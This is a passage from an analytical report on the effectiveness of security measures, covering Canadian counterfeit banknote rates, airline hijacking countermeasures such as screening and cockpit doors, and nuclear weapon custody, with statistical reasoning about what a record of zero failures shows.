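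The Bank's next notes made counterfeiting worse. It had planned to print them on a new material with a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, but the supplier withdrew in December 1999. The Bank instead issued a $10 note on plain cotton paper in 2001, with three shiny maple leaves improvised to replace the planned watermark, and a similar $5 note a year later. Moxley and colleagues also mention budget cuts and talk of a cashless society, which made the Bank reluctant to spend on research. In 2004 there were 1,292 fakes per million genuine $10 notes. The RCMP counted over 648,000 counterfeits of all denominations that year, compared with about 100,000 a year between 1998 and 2002. Judson cites theoretical work in which only very low or very high levels of counterfeiting can last, and Canada's sudden jump is consistent with this.

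The Bank responded with the striped notes described above, issuing the $20, $50 and $100 in 2004 and upgrading the $10 and $5 over the next two years. The rate for all notes fell from 470 ppm in 2004 (RCMP) to 326 in 2005 and 221 in 2006 (Bank of Canada), then to 133 in July 2007 (RCMP). By 2010 it was 35 ppm (Bank of Canada, *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada*, 2020). The early figures are approximate; the Bank counted 552,700 counterfeits in 2004, well below the RCMP's count. The Bank did not issue polymer (plastic) notes until 2011, so they cannot have caused this part of the fall.

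### Who deserves the credit

The Bank attributed the decline up to 2006 mainly to the new notes and police operations, but also mentioned stricter courts and better checks by retailers. The evidence is strongest for the new notes. Nearly three-quarters of the counterfeits found between 2004 and 2006 imitated older series, even though the new series made up 87% of notes in active circulation, excluding the $5, by the end of 2006. Old and new notes circulated in the same shops, under the same police and courts, so those factors can't explain why counterfeiters mostly copied the old ones.

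The comparison still overstates what the new design achieved, because a forger who copies an old $20 to avoid the harder new one might try the new one if it were the only choice. Jamaica's figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2025, its central bank found fewer counterfeits of its polymer notes than of its cotton ones, although polymer made up 96.8% of the currency by value (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The bank considers it too early for firm conclusions.

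Old notes are also the most vulnerable part of a currency as long as shops accept them. In 2002 and 2003, Canada had a wave of counterfeits of a series that had long been out of circulation. The Bank of Canada therefore began to withdraw old notes faster and to discourage people from using them. A central bank can replace almost all of its notes within a few years, an advantage few defenders have. The polymer series cost close to $20 million to develop, less than a cent for each of the roughly two billion notes in circulation.

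Policing probably contributed to the decline, because a few groups produced much of the fake money. One group in British Columbia accounted for about a fifth of the $13 million in counterfeits recorded across Canada in 2004. In Winnipeg, counterfeits stopped appearing after police arrested a ringleader in 2005. But many members of the British Columbia group went on to work independently after the arrests in that group. The RCMP set up its special counterfeiting teams in 2006 and launched them officially in May 2007, too late to explain the first half of the decline.

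There is little evidence on the effect of sentencing and retailer checks beyond the Bank's own judgment. The Bank gave prosecutors an affidavit on the harm done by counterfeiting and said they used it successfully. It started its campaign to train retailers in 2004, when it introduced the new notes. The training and the new notes also depend on each other, since training helps only if the notes have features worth checking.

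The RCMP also linked the decline in counterfeiting to payment card fraud, which grew between 2004 and 2007 into a crime worth almost $400 million a year. Organized criminals found it more lucrative and less risky than forging money. They may have switched because the new notes had made forgery unprofitable, which would be displacement, or because cards had become so easy to exploit, in which case the notes deserve less credit. The RCMP's assessment supports both readings. In either case, Canadians lost far more to card fraud than they had ever lost to counterfeit notes.

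### Polymer notes and the return of the printers

When polymer notes made up 75% of the Canadian notes in circulation, only 0.56 per million of them were counterfeit, according to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes*. The rate across all notes was still 36 per million in 2014, no lower than in 2010, and most of that year's counterfeits were $20 notes. The number of counterfeits then fell by 74% in 2015. Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers* (2016) attributes the drop to polymer and adds that many of the remaining counterfeits imitated older paper notes.

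Forgers adapted within a few years. The last two columns below are calculated from the Bank of Canada's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian bank notes*, which break down the fakes by the series they imitate.

| Year | Counterfeits found | Per million notes in circulation | Share imitating polymer notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17,494 | 9 | 37% |
| 2017 | 22,789 | 11 | 71% |
| 2018 | 33,405 | 16 | 77% |
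| 2019 | 33,705 | 15 | 84% |
| 2020 | 18,942 | 8 | 83% |

In 2019 there were at least 13 counterfeits per million polymer notes, more than twenty times the early figure. Some increase was inevitable once few paper notes were left to copy. Still, a new design's first results are evidently a poor guide to how it will do once forgers have had time to study it.

The Bank of Canada's latest official rate is 9 counterfeits passed per million genuine notes in 2024, against a target of no more than 30. The number of counterfeits passed rose from 22,478 in 2024 to 42,204 in 2025. If there were between 2.5 and 3 billion genuine notes, the 2025 rate was about 14 to 17 per million. Police seized another 154,622 counterfeits before anyone could pass them.

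Forgers' methods have also changed. In 2007 the RCMP described professional offset printers, who use the presses found in commercial print shops, as a dying breed responsible for less than 2% of counterfeits. In 2025 offset presses produced 62% of the counterfeits passed or seized. The Bank of Canada plans to issue a new $20 note with enhanced security features in early 2027, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

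### How much of the decline is due to less use of cash

A forger needs someone to accept a note by hand, so there are fewer opportunities when people pay by card. During the pandemic, the number of counterfeits found in Canada fell by 44% between 2019 and 2020, while the number of genuine notes rose by 9%. The counterfeiting rate therefore fell by about half without any comparable change in the notes. *Counterfeit currency* (Schroeder and Scott-Doornink, 2023) briefly links the drop to the switch to other forms of payment. Closed shops and borders may also have contributed. The euro area also had exceptionally few counterfeits after the pandemic, but the number later rose.

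Falling cash use is a much weaker explanation for Canada's earlier success. The Bank counted 90% fewer counterfeits in 2010 than in 2004. Cash payments would have had to fall about tenfold to explain that drop on their own, but in 2007 Canadians still used cash for 63% of transactions under $25.

Notes that people keep at home also distort the rate. The value of Canadian notes in circulation grew by almost 80% between 2014 and 2024, even as card payments increased. Some of those extra notes are probably savings, which enlarge the total without giving forgers more chances to pass counterfeits. The number of counterfeits passed fell by 64% over the decade, but the rate fell by 75%. Both declines also look larger because 2014 was an unusually bad year. The count in 2015 was 16,445, lower than in 2024.

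### What the counts miss

Measured counterfeiting rates largely omit failed attempts, and Canada's seizures are a poor substitute for that missing data. Police seized 79% of the known counterfeits in 2025, compared with 18% in 2014, but one raid can yield a whole stockpile that the forger might never have managed to sell, and a fake that a cashier hands back may not be counted as either seized or passed. The rates also omit some successful attempts, because a person who discovers a fake has an incentive to pass it on rather than report it and take the loss.

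The most serious gap is counterfeits good enough to fool the Federal Reserve's machines, which would be missing from both of Judson's sources unless someone else caught them first. Judson assumes that the Federal Reserve detects every counterfeit it receives. This seems reasonable for ordinary fakes, because nearly 90% of the counterfeits of $20 bills and smaller denominations are so crude that a person with minimal training or a fairly simple machine can spot them. She estimates that better fakes of these denominations make up less than one in 200,000 notes.

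The best-known candidate is the $100 "supernote" that Quercioli and Smith attribute to North Korea. Investigators can evidently recognize it, since it has a name, but counts based on what banks and shops hand in may miss many copies. More copies could be abroad, where American authorities depend on foreign banks and police to report them. Judson thinks a large pool of counterfeits is unlikely to stay outside the banking system for long, especially within the United States. Part of her reasoning is that good fakes are expensive and that the forger has to spread them ever more widely as victims grow cautious. A government that does not need a profit might accept these costs.

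## Hijacking: before-and-after studies of screening and cockpit doors

Counts of hijackings miss far fewer cases than counts of counterfeit banknotes, because a hijacked airliner makes the news within hours, while a fake note can circulate unnoticed for weeks. Hijackings dropped sharply after 1972 and again around 2001. Economists and criminologists have used statistical models to study the drop of the 1970s, when US airports began screening every passenger. The later drop, which many people credit to stronger cockpit doors, is harder to explain because several things changed within a few months.

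### What the counts include

According to a 2017 Our World in Data article, the world never had more than ten hijackings in a year before 1968. From 1968 to 1972 there were 305, or about 61 a year, though only 46 people died in them. From 1973 there were usually 20 to 40 a year. There were 11 in 2001, including the four on September 11, and very few in the years from then to 2017.

People still try to get into cockpits. Skores (2026), in *What an airline passenger encounters when they try to storm a cockpit*, describes a man who tried to open an exit door and force his way into the cockpit on a Frontier Airlines flight from Puerto Rico to Chicago in May 2026. That November, US authorities accused a man of threatening to blow up a United Airlines flight from Newark and trying to enter its cockpit. The plane landed in New Orleans as planned, and police arrested him there, according to *Attempted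 hijacking by illegal renews calls* in The Highland County Press.

Whether such incidents count as attempted hijackings depends on the definition. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) counts an attempt when someone seizes an aircraft or clearly announces the intention to. It lists 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003. Much of its data comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which left out anyone caught before passing the airline's security gate. The FAA data includes someone arrested on the bridge to the aircraft but not someone arrested at the ticket counter. Screening can therefore lower the count of attempts both by discouraging people and by catching them too early to be counted.

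The FAA calls a hijacking successful if the hijackers take control, reach their destination or parachute out, and avoid immediate arrest or death. By that definition, the September 11 attacks count as failures because the hijackers died. The definition also doesn't cover entry to the cockpit, which has been the most important breach since 2001. As long as crews obeyed armed passengers, a hijacker could control a plane from the cabin, and neither Our World in Data nor Dugan and colleagues report how often hijackers entered the cockpit.

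Most hijackers were not terrorists. Fahey, LaFree and colleagues (2011), in *A Situational Model for Distinguishing Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Aerial Hijackings, 1948–2007*, classified 122 of 1,019 hijackings as terrorism. Many of the other hijackers wanted transportation or money. People with those aims usually plan to survive, so the prospect of capture should deter them more than it deters terrorists.

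### Six measures in two and a half years

Attempts on flights from US airports peaked at 39 in 1969, and those on flights from other countries at 64 in 1970. Many of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. Others wanted ransom, especially after November 1971, when a man calling himself D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000, parachuted from a Northwest Orient airliner and disappeared. Dugan and colleagues identify six major countermeasures:

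- In October 1970, Cuba made hijacking a crime.
- In January 1972, the FAA ordered airlines to screen passengers and baggage more tightly, by one or more methods such as behavioral profiles, identity checks, metal detectors and physical searches.
- In August 1972, the FAA told airlines to search anyone who fit a hijacker's profile before letting them board.
- On January 5, 1973, US airports installed metal detectors, as part of a program that required airlines to search all passengers and carry-on bags.
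- On February 3, 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial.
- On February 5, 1973, the FAA required local police officers at every passenger checkpoint during boarding.

There were only two hijacking attempts on flights from US airports in 1973. Attempts elsewhere fell more slowly, to a low of 14 in 1975, as other countries gradually installed their own metal detectors.

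### How many hijackings the 1973 measures prevented

Landes (1977), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, estimated how many hijackings the United States would have had without the new measures. Landes found that hijackings were less frequent when hijackers were more likely to be caught, more likely to go to prison once caught, or given longer sentences. Landes then used these relationships, estimated from data up to 1972, to project hijackings for 1973 to 1976, assuming that mandatory screening had never started and that the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level.

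On those assumptions, 41 to 67 more hijackings would have occurred without the measures than the 11 that did, so the measures would have prevented 79% to 86% of the total. Screening added about $194 million to security costs over the four years, excluding passengers' time, and Landes put the cost of deterring one hijacking at $3.24 million to $9.25 million. Those figures imply that screening deterred 21 to 60 hijackings, so Landes apparently did not attribute the whole difference to screening.

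The forecast depends on the conditions of 1972 lasting for four more years. The wave of hijackings might have subsided without any new measures, and the agreement with Cuba came within a month of the metal detectors. Attempts on US flights rose again, to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983, while screening was still in force. The number of people who wanted to hijack a plane evidently kept changing for reasons that had little to do with checkpoints.

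Dugan and colleagues studied 826 hijacking attempts worldwide up to 1985. They estimated how the hazard (the rate at which the next attempt follows) changed after each measure, controlling for the hijackers' motives, recent successes and the long-term trend. They had to treat the three measures of January and February 1973 as one because they came so close together. The percentages below are calculated from their coefficients and standard errors.

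| Attempts included | Number | Change in the rate of new attempts after the 1973 measures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | −72% to −46% |
| Flights from US airports | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| Flights from elsewhere | 556 | −48% | −65% to −22% |
| Nonterrorist | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | −76% to +17% |

Hijackings fell most on flights from US airports, which adopted the measures first. When Dugan and colleagues tested later dates in place of February 1973, they found no significant effect. Both results support the view that the measures themselves reduced hijackings.

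The model's results for the January 1972 order are harder to accept. The order applied only to US airports, but afterwards the rate of attempts roughly doubled on US flights and fell by about 40% elsewhere. A US screening order is unlikely to have caused either change, so the model's estimates must also reflect other influences, some of which may have affected the 1973 estimates too.

Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced nonterrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. Their evidence for a difference is weak. Their estimate for terrorist hijackings is also a large fall, of 47%, but with only 123 cases it is too uncertain to rule out no change. When they compared the two estimates directly, the difference was well within what chance could produce (z = 0.78). Terrorists may still be harder to deter, but the data include too few terrorist hijackings to settle the question.

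Cuba's decision to make hijacking a crime also seems to have helped, by making Cuba a less attractive destination rather than by protecting aircraft. The rate of attempts to reach Cuba fell by about a third, and their estimated chance of success fell from 86% to 50%.

### Why fewer successes can mean fewer attempts

The calculations for repeated attempts earlier in this report assumed that the number of attempts didn't depend on the chance of a breach. With hijacking the two were probably linked, because successful hijackers had imitators. Holden (1986), whose results Dugan and colleagues summarize, estimated this effect for US hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for transportation led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful hijacking for ransom led to two more, with a median delay of 44 days. Neither failed US hijackings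 nor hijackings abroad had such an effect.

Let r be the number of attempts that each success inspires and s the share of attempts that succeed. One spontaneous attempt then inspires r × s others on average, each of these inspires r × s more, and so on. As long as r × s is below 1, the total is

1 + rs + (rs)² + … = 1/(1 − rs).

In this simple model, r × s is also the share of all attempts that earlier successes inspired. Holden put that share at 85% for ransom hijackings. If r was 2, about 43% of attempts must have succeeded, and each spontaneous attempt led to an average of 6.7 attempts, including itself. If more than half had succeeded, each attempt would have inspired more than one other on average, and the number of attempts would have kept growing until something changed.

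If better security let only 5% of attempts succeed, the total would fall from 6.7 to 1.1 attempts for each spontaneous one, a drop of 83%, even if the measures discouraged nobody directly. For transportation hijackings, where Holden attributed 53% of attempts to earlier successes, the same change would cut attempts by about half. The 5% is realistic because Dugan and colleagues estimate that the chance of success on a typical flight from a US airport fell from 30% to 5% after February 1973. This calculation combines results from different models, so it illustrates how the mechanism could work but does not measure its actual effect.

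Holden's interpretation could also be wrong, because hijackings might cluster for some other reason, such as a political crisis that motivates several people at once. Dugan and colleagues find some support for imitation, since the rate of new attempts rose after a rapid series of successes. They report no such effect for closely spaced attempts when they count failures as well as successes. But their coefficient for the time since the previous attempt is negative, which suggests that the rate was higher after a shorter gap.

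If Holden is broadly right, a defense can bring attempts down to a low level without being near perfect, as long as it keeps successes rare enough that each one leads, on average, to much less than one further success.

### The hardened door

On September 11, 2001, hijackers took over four airliners and flew them themselves. In January 2002 the FAA adopted standards for cockpit doors that would resist forced entry and small-arms fire. They also covered the door's fastenings and the surrounding structure, since a strong door in a weak frame would be of little use. Operators of more than 6,000 planes had to install such doors by April 9, 2003, according to Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*. Foreign airlines that served the United States had to do the same.

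Each door typically cost $30,000 to $50,000 to buy and install. The total cost to airlines was an estimated $300 million to $500 million over ten years, including the extra fuel needed to carry heavier doors.

Crews must also keep the door locked while the plane is in operation, and a 2007 rule allows them to open it only for authorized people, using an FAA-approved procedure. Before unlocking it, they must use a visual device to check that the area outside is secure, according to the FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023). But a locked door can also protect a hijacker who has got into the cockpit or a pilot who intends to crash the plane, as in the Germanwings disaster of 2015.

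The cockpit door was a practical chokepoint to strengthen everywhere because there were few enough doors for airlines to replace them all in about fifteen months.

### How much credit the door deserves

Hijackings began to fall before airlines installed the new cockpit doors, so the doors cannot explain the early part of the decline. Outside the United States, Dugan and colleagues list peaks of 39 attempts in 1990, 31 in 1993 and 21 in 2000. The United States had no attempts from 1992 until July 2000, when police or security staff caught a lone hijacker at Kennedy Airport before takeoff. Worldwide, 2001 already had few hijackings by historical standards.

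Passengers began resisting hijackers before airlines reinforced cockpit doors. On United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth plane hijacked on September 11, people learned what had happened to the other planes and fought back. They were too late to keep the hijackers out of the cockpit, but their resistance kept the plane from reaching its target. It crashed in Pennsylvania, killing everyone on board. In May 2003, crew and passengers on an Australian domestic flight overpowered a man with two wooden stakes who was trying to reach the cockpit and had stabbed two flight attendants. Stewart and Mueller wrote in 2008 that passengers and crew had foiled more hijackings than doors or air marshals had. That comparison somewhat understates the doors' effect, because nobody can count the people they deterred from trying.

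Passengers are not always a reliable defense. Stewart and Mueller cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who imagined a plane with more hijackers than passengers, and a hijacker who convinces everyone he is not suicidal. Passengers also need time to understand what is happening.

Crews also received new instructions. Before 2001, airlines trained them to cooperate, land the plane and leave the rest to negotiators. This was reasonable because most hijackings ended with little or no loss of life. Months before September 11, Chechen hijackers forced a Russian airliner to fly to Saudi Arabia, where security forces overpowered them with almost no deaths. Under the old instructions, a stronger door might have accomplished little, because a hijacker could have threatened a passenger until the pilots opened it. The new instructions would have been hard to follow behind a flimsy door. The door and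 the instructions made each other more effective, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

Airport screening became stricter during the same period. Patrick Smith, a pilot quoted by Stewart and Mueller, doubted that weapons had been decisive, because the hijackers mainly exploited people's expectations of how a hijacking would go. Still, screening makes it harder to bring guns or explosives on board, and passengers and cockpit doors would be weaker defenses against those. Covert tests at checkpoints offer more direct evidence of how much screening catches.

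Fewer people may also have been willing to hijack a plane. Someone who wants a ransom or a free flight now faces passengers who assume that he intends to kill them. Some older motives had also faded. Up to 1985, more hijacked flights came from Poland than from any other country except the United States and Colombia. Many of the hijackers there were presumably trying to escape communist rule, which ended in Poland in 1989. Some terrorists may have turned to other kinds of attack, and others were not very capable. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) cites research, based on court records and interviews with officials in Spain and Britain, which found that Islamist militants there planned badly and made many mistakes.

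No study separates the effect of the doors from all these changes. US airlines installed them within a short period, which left no comparable group of planes without them. The doors probably account for only a modest part of the fall in attempts, which has several other explanations. They have likely done more to keep attackers from reaching the controls, especially a lone attacker without tools, but even that is a judgment based on how the doors work.

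### Estimates for each layer

In their 2008 paper, Stewart and Mueller assumed that security before boarding prevented half of all potential repeats of September 11. They divided the other half equally among the cockpit door, resistance by crew and passengers, and air marshals, so the door's share was 16.67%. That figure is an assumption, chosen for lack of anything better, and not a finding.

Their conclusion from it is more robust. They assumed that without the new measures there would be one attack of that scale every ten years, or an average of 300 deaths a year. At $40 million a year, the doors then cost about $800,000 for each life saved, below the $1 million to $10 million that US regulators typically accept. The doors would still meet the $10 million limit if they prevented only 1.33% of attacks. Air marshals cost $900 million a year and were on perhaps a tenth of the flights at risk,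 which came to $180 million for each life saved.

The 2013 paper uses the formula for independent layers. Stewart and Mueller assumed that each of eleven checks before boarding stops 10% of the plots that reach it. On the plane, they gave passengers a 5% chance of stopping the hijackers, the flight crew 10%, police officers who happen to be on board 1%, and the hardened door 75%. They also gave 75% to a "secondary barrier", a light gate that protects the cockpit while the door is open. The second row below is calculated from their inputs.

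| Defenses in place | Share of plots stopped |
|---|---|
| Checks before boarding | 69% |
| Also passengers, crew and police on board | 73% |
| Also hardened doors | 93% |
| Also secondary barriers | 98% |

These effectiveness figures are all judgments. Stewart and Mueller consider most of them conservative, and they cite other estimates of 50% to 85% for checkpoint screening alone. But even 93% is well short of near-perfect reliability. If ten serious plots each had a 93% chance of failing, there would be about an even chance that at least one succeeded. Nobody has repeated the September 11 attacks in 25 years, so either the defenses are considerably better than these figures or very few capable groups have tried.

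Stewart and Mueller then asked how often terrorists would have to attempt such an attack for each extra measure to be worth its cost. The break-even rate is

annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × added share of plots stopped).

They used a loss of $50 billion per attack, roughly midway between $10 billion, their estimate for an attack like the one on the Pentagon, and $100 billion, half the total cost of September 11. The arithmetic makes sense only if "attacks" means plots that would succeed if there were no security.

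| Measure added to the other defenses | Annual cost | Added share of plots stopped | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 points | one attack in about 200 years |
| Armed volunteer pilots | $22 million | 2 points | one in about 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 a year |

The costs come mostly from budgets and purchase prices and are more reliable than the other inputs. Rounding makes the figure for air marshals generous. Stewart and Mueller's best estimate of the marshals' contribution was 0.6 points, which would raise the break-even rate to about four attacks a year. For the hardened door, the same method gives a break-even rate of one attack in about 250 years, using the 2008 cost and the 20 points the door adds in their model.

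The barrier's estimated benefit is sensitive to the assumptions: it is 3 points if the barrier works half as well as the door, and 15 points if the door is half as effective as assumed. But for losses from $10 billion to $200 billion, the barrier's break-even rate never exceeds 4.5% a year. The ranking of the measures is therefore much more trustworthy than the percentages. An inexpensive barrier on every plane can be worthwhile even if attacks are very rare, while an expensive team on a small fraction of flights is justified only if attacks are frequent.

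Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that the layers may not be independent. Their model also does not directly cover an attack timed for when several layers are weak at once.

### When the door opens in flight

Pilots have to use the toilet, eat and change shifts, so the cockpit door can't stay closed throughout a long flight. While it is open, its strength doesn't matter, and a nearby attacker may get in before anyone can react.

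RTCA, an organization that develops aviation standards, used highly trained attackers and defenders to test how well crews could protect the door during these moments. According to Stewart and Mueller, the trials found that having crew members block the way without additional equipment did "not produce satisfactory results". RTCA's 2011 study also concluded that hijackers could conceivably take over the cockpit in seconds. It did not count passengers as a dependable defense because they would hardly have time to recognize the attack, let alone organize.

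The open door is therefore a common-cause failure. An attacker who sits near the front and waits for the door to open may get past the door, the crew and the passengers together, without having to force anything.

The trials assumed a team of fit, armed and well-trained attackers. Stewart and Mueller doubt that many terrorists meet that description, and an armed team must first get its weapons past the checkpoint. The trials therefore showed that a weakness exists, but not how often anyone could exploit it. According to the FAA, RTCA's guidance after the trials describes combinations of people, procedures and equipment without recommending one over another.

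### The slow arrival of secondary barriers

A secondary barrier closes off the space in front of the cockpit door before the crew opens it. The barrier only has to delay an attacker until someone can close and lock the door again. Under the FAA's standard, it must resist intrusion, let the crew see into the cabin, and stop a person from reaching through to touch the cockpit door.

United Airlines began installing barriers in 2004, but the FAA says that airlines have since removed most of the early ones, for reasons it does not know. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to require barriers on new passenger aircraft and gave it a year to issue the order. The FAA issued its final rule in June 2023 and gave airlines another two years to comply. It had given them less time to fit hardened doors to existing planes after September 11.

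The public comments on the rule show why it took so long. Pilots' unions wanted a one-year deadline, arguing that some manufacturers had offered barriers before. Manufacturers and airlines asked for three years because each type of aircraft and cabin layout would need its own design. Brazil's aviation regulator pointed out that neither it nor the International Civil Aviation Organization had identified the lack of barriers as a security problem. The FAA estimated that each barrier would cost $35,000 to buy and install, and the whole rule $20 million to $29 million a year. At the upper figure, the barriers would pay for themselves under Stewart and Mueller's method if there were one attack about every 86 years, instead of one every 200.

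In July 2025 the FAA delayed the secondary barrier requirement by one year (Shepardson 2025, *US FAA grants one-year delay for secondary cockpit barrier rule*). A trade group for the major airlines had asked for two years, because the FAA had not yet approved a barrier or authorized any manuals or training programs. Horizon Air requested another year in February 2026, after Embraer told it that the barrier already certified for the E175 would not fit Horizon's planes (Air Data News, *Horizon Air seeks deadline extension for cockpit barrier rule*). JetBlue also sought an extension, to July 2027, because Airbus did not expect the barrier for JetBlue's A220 jets to be certified in time (Walsh, *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay*).

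Kirby (2026), in *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*, reports that the general exemption ended on August 25, 2026, though Walsh gives the deadline as July 31. New passenger aircraft for US airlines must now have the barrier, with what the pilots' union calls "very limited exemptions". The rule does not cover cargo planes or foreign airlines. It also lets airlines seek permission to temporarily fly a plane with a broken barrier, because the FAA does not consider the barrier essential for safe operation.

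Planes already in service are not required to have a secondary barrier either, so an attacker who knows this can choose an older plane. The union wants the FAA to require retrofits, so that protection does not depend on "which aircraft happens to show up at the gate". The FAA said in 2023 that this would need a separate rule. Without one, some US airliners could still be flying without a secondary barrier in the mid-2040s, if aircraft last the 20 years that Stewart and Mueller assume.

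## Nuclear weapons: what a record without a known theft shows

Hijacking attempts were frequent enough for economists to estimate how much new security measures reduced them. They can't do the same for thefts of nuclear weapons, because there are no known cases. *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, a 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, found no known weapon thefts but nearly 20 cases since 1992 in which governments had seized stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), the materials that can fuel a bomb. We can learn more by comparing these two records than from the absence of known weapon thefts alone.

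### Lost weapons and missing suitcases

The US military's list of nuclear weapon accidents should include any theft, because a 1978 Navy definition, reprinted by the Center for Defense Information, counted the "seizure, theft, or loss" of a weapon or component as an accident. The official list has 32 accidents between about 1950 and 1980 and none since, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). Schlosser, who wrote a history of these accidents, warned that the list omits many close calls. A study from the 1970s found that at least 1,200 US weapons had been involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968, according to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*.

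No nuclear weapon is known to have been stolen, but the US military has lost control of some. It never recovered six, only one of which could have produced a nuclear explosion when it went missing, according to Popular Science's *The US military doesn’t know where 6 of its nuclear weapons are*. One of the six is probably still in the water off Tybee Island, Georgia. In February 1958, a bomber collided with a fighter jet near Savannah, and the bomber's pilot tried three times to land before dropping the bomb, according to Task & Purpose.

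Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council, made a more worrying claim. In May 1997 he told visiting members of the US Congress that he could locate only 48 of 132 suitcase-sized nuclear devices, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Deny Claims Of Missing Nuclear Weapons*. He later gave other totals, from 100 to 500. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suitcase Nukes* (2002) concluded that it was unlikely any were missing. Nobody knew whether Lebed's commission had checked actual weapons or only paperwork, and almost everyone who spoke about it had a possible ulterior motive. Lebed was running for governor, and Russian officials would probably have denied a loss even if one had occurred.

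A follow-up with the same title, *Suitcase Nukes* (Sokov, 2004), reports that the commission's chairman later said it had finished its work and physically counted the devices. The devices also needed new parts about every six months, so one that disappeared in the early 1990s would by now produce little or no nuclear yield. Lebed's claim remains unproven, but outsiders can't fully disprove it because much of the evidence against it is the word of Russian officials.

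### How the United States guards its weapons

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, describes in general terms how the military keeps custody of nuclear weapons. The military must deny unauthorized people access to a weapon and, if that fails, do whatever is necessary to regain control immediately. Sensors and patrols should detect intruders as far from the weapon as possible, and barriers should then delay them until guards can defeat them. Barriers and alarms are of little use without each other. For example, if a wall takes ten minutes to break through but the alarm sounds in the ninth minute, guards who need five minutes to arrive will be too late.

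All this is easier to pay for when there are few sites. The Belfer Center cites an estimate of 150 US bombs in Europe, at six air bases in five countries. Nuclear weapons are also, as the Center puts it, "large, countable objects", so staff can check each one against an inventory.

Other rules deal with insiders. People who work with the weapons must pass a background investigation, a medical screening, a review of their personnel file and an interview, and supervisors reevaluate them periodically. The two-person rule described earlier also applies, and both people must be certified and know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized act. A lone traitor therefore needs an accomplice or an inattentive partner. Partners may be inattentive because people tend to shirk when others share the job. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter on security engineering, gives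 the example of six US warheads that went missing for 36 hours in 2007.

Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming the weapon. Some have systems that damage critical parts when someone tampers with the weapon. The Department of Defense notes that not every weapon has all of these features. A thief could still carry away a locked weapon, but it would be less useful. In the deterrence condition given earlier, guards reduce p, the chance of success, and locks reduce b, the benefit. The benefit doesn't fall to zero, because a thief might eventually defeat the lock or build another bomb from the material inside the weapon.

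The handbook gives numerical limits for accidents. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime under normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. The security standard sets objectives, such as preventing loss of control, but no probabilities. This difference is understandable, because engineers can repeatedly expose a component to fire and shock but have no comparable way to test security against a representative sample of thieves.

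### The sentry on the runway

Custody was once much weaker. In 1960 a team from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited European bases where the United States kept nuclear weapons. According to Bunn, the team saw aircraft at one base with foreign pilots and fully operational American weapons, ready to take off immediately. The only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. In an account quoted in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a sentry at a German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the plane started to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

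The visit led the government to develop the first coded locks and install them on its weapons in Europe. President Kennedy later ordered technical controls for the 7,000 weapons the United States had dispersed to NATO commands. *Nuclear Command and Control* places that order after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, whereas Bunn traces the locks to the 1960 visit. The government presented the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, but Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, was more worried about American officers who might use a weapon on their own judgment in a crisis. This account of the locks' origin does not mention terrorists who might steal a weapon.

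A technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn the code to its lock, so the designers could not give every weapon the same code. They considered sharing codes within small batches. US systems now use cryptography that lets a master code unlock a single weapon without letting anyone derive the master code from that weapon's code.

Sagan, who made the earlier argument about extra guards, saw a deeper conflict in the military's orders. Commanders had to be able to use the weapons at any moment and also never allow a serious accident or an unauthorized use. In a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he calls doing both impossible. He concludes that Cold War custodians did worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He was writing about accidents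 and unauthorized use, but his judgment also fits the lone sentry, since there had been no known theft by 1960.

### How little a zero can prove

As before, a defense stops all of n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the breach probability of each. If p were high enough to push that chance below 5%, a clean record would have required unusual luck. The 95% upper bound is therefore the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

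p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very nearly 3/n, the rule of three described earlier. For small n, the bound is so high that the record provides almost no evidence of reliability.

| Attempts, all stopped | Breach probability could be as high as | Stopping rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

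For nuclear weapons, the number of attempts, n, is unknown and may be zero. The veteran Bunn spoke to said that nobody had tried to take a US weapon before 1973. The veteran had watched experts at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, begin to examine the routes an attacker might use, and the experts found many gaping vulnerabilities. If the veteran was right that nobody had tried, almost three decades without a theft were compatible with any stopping rate.

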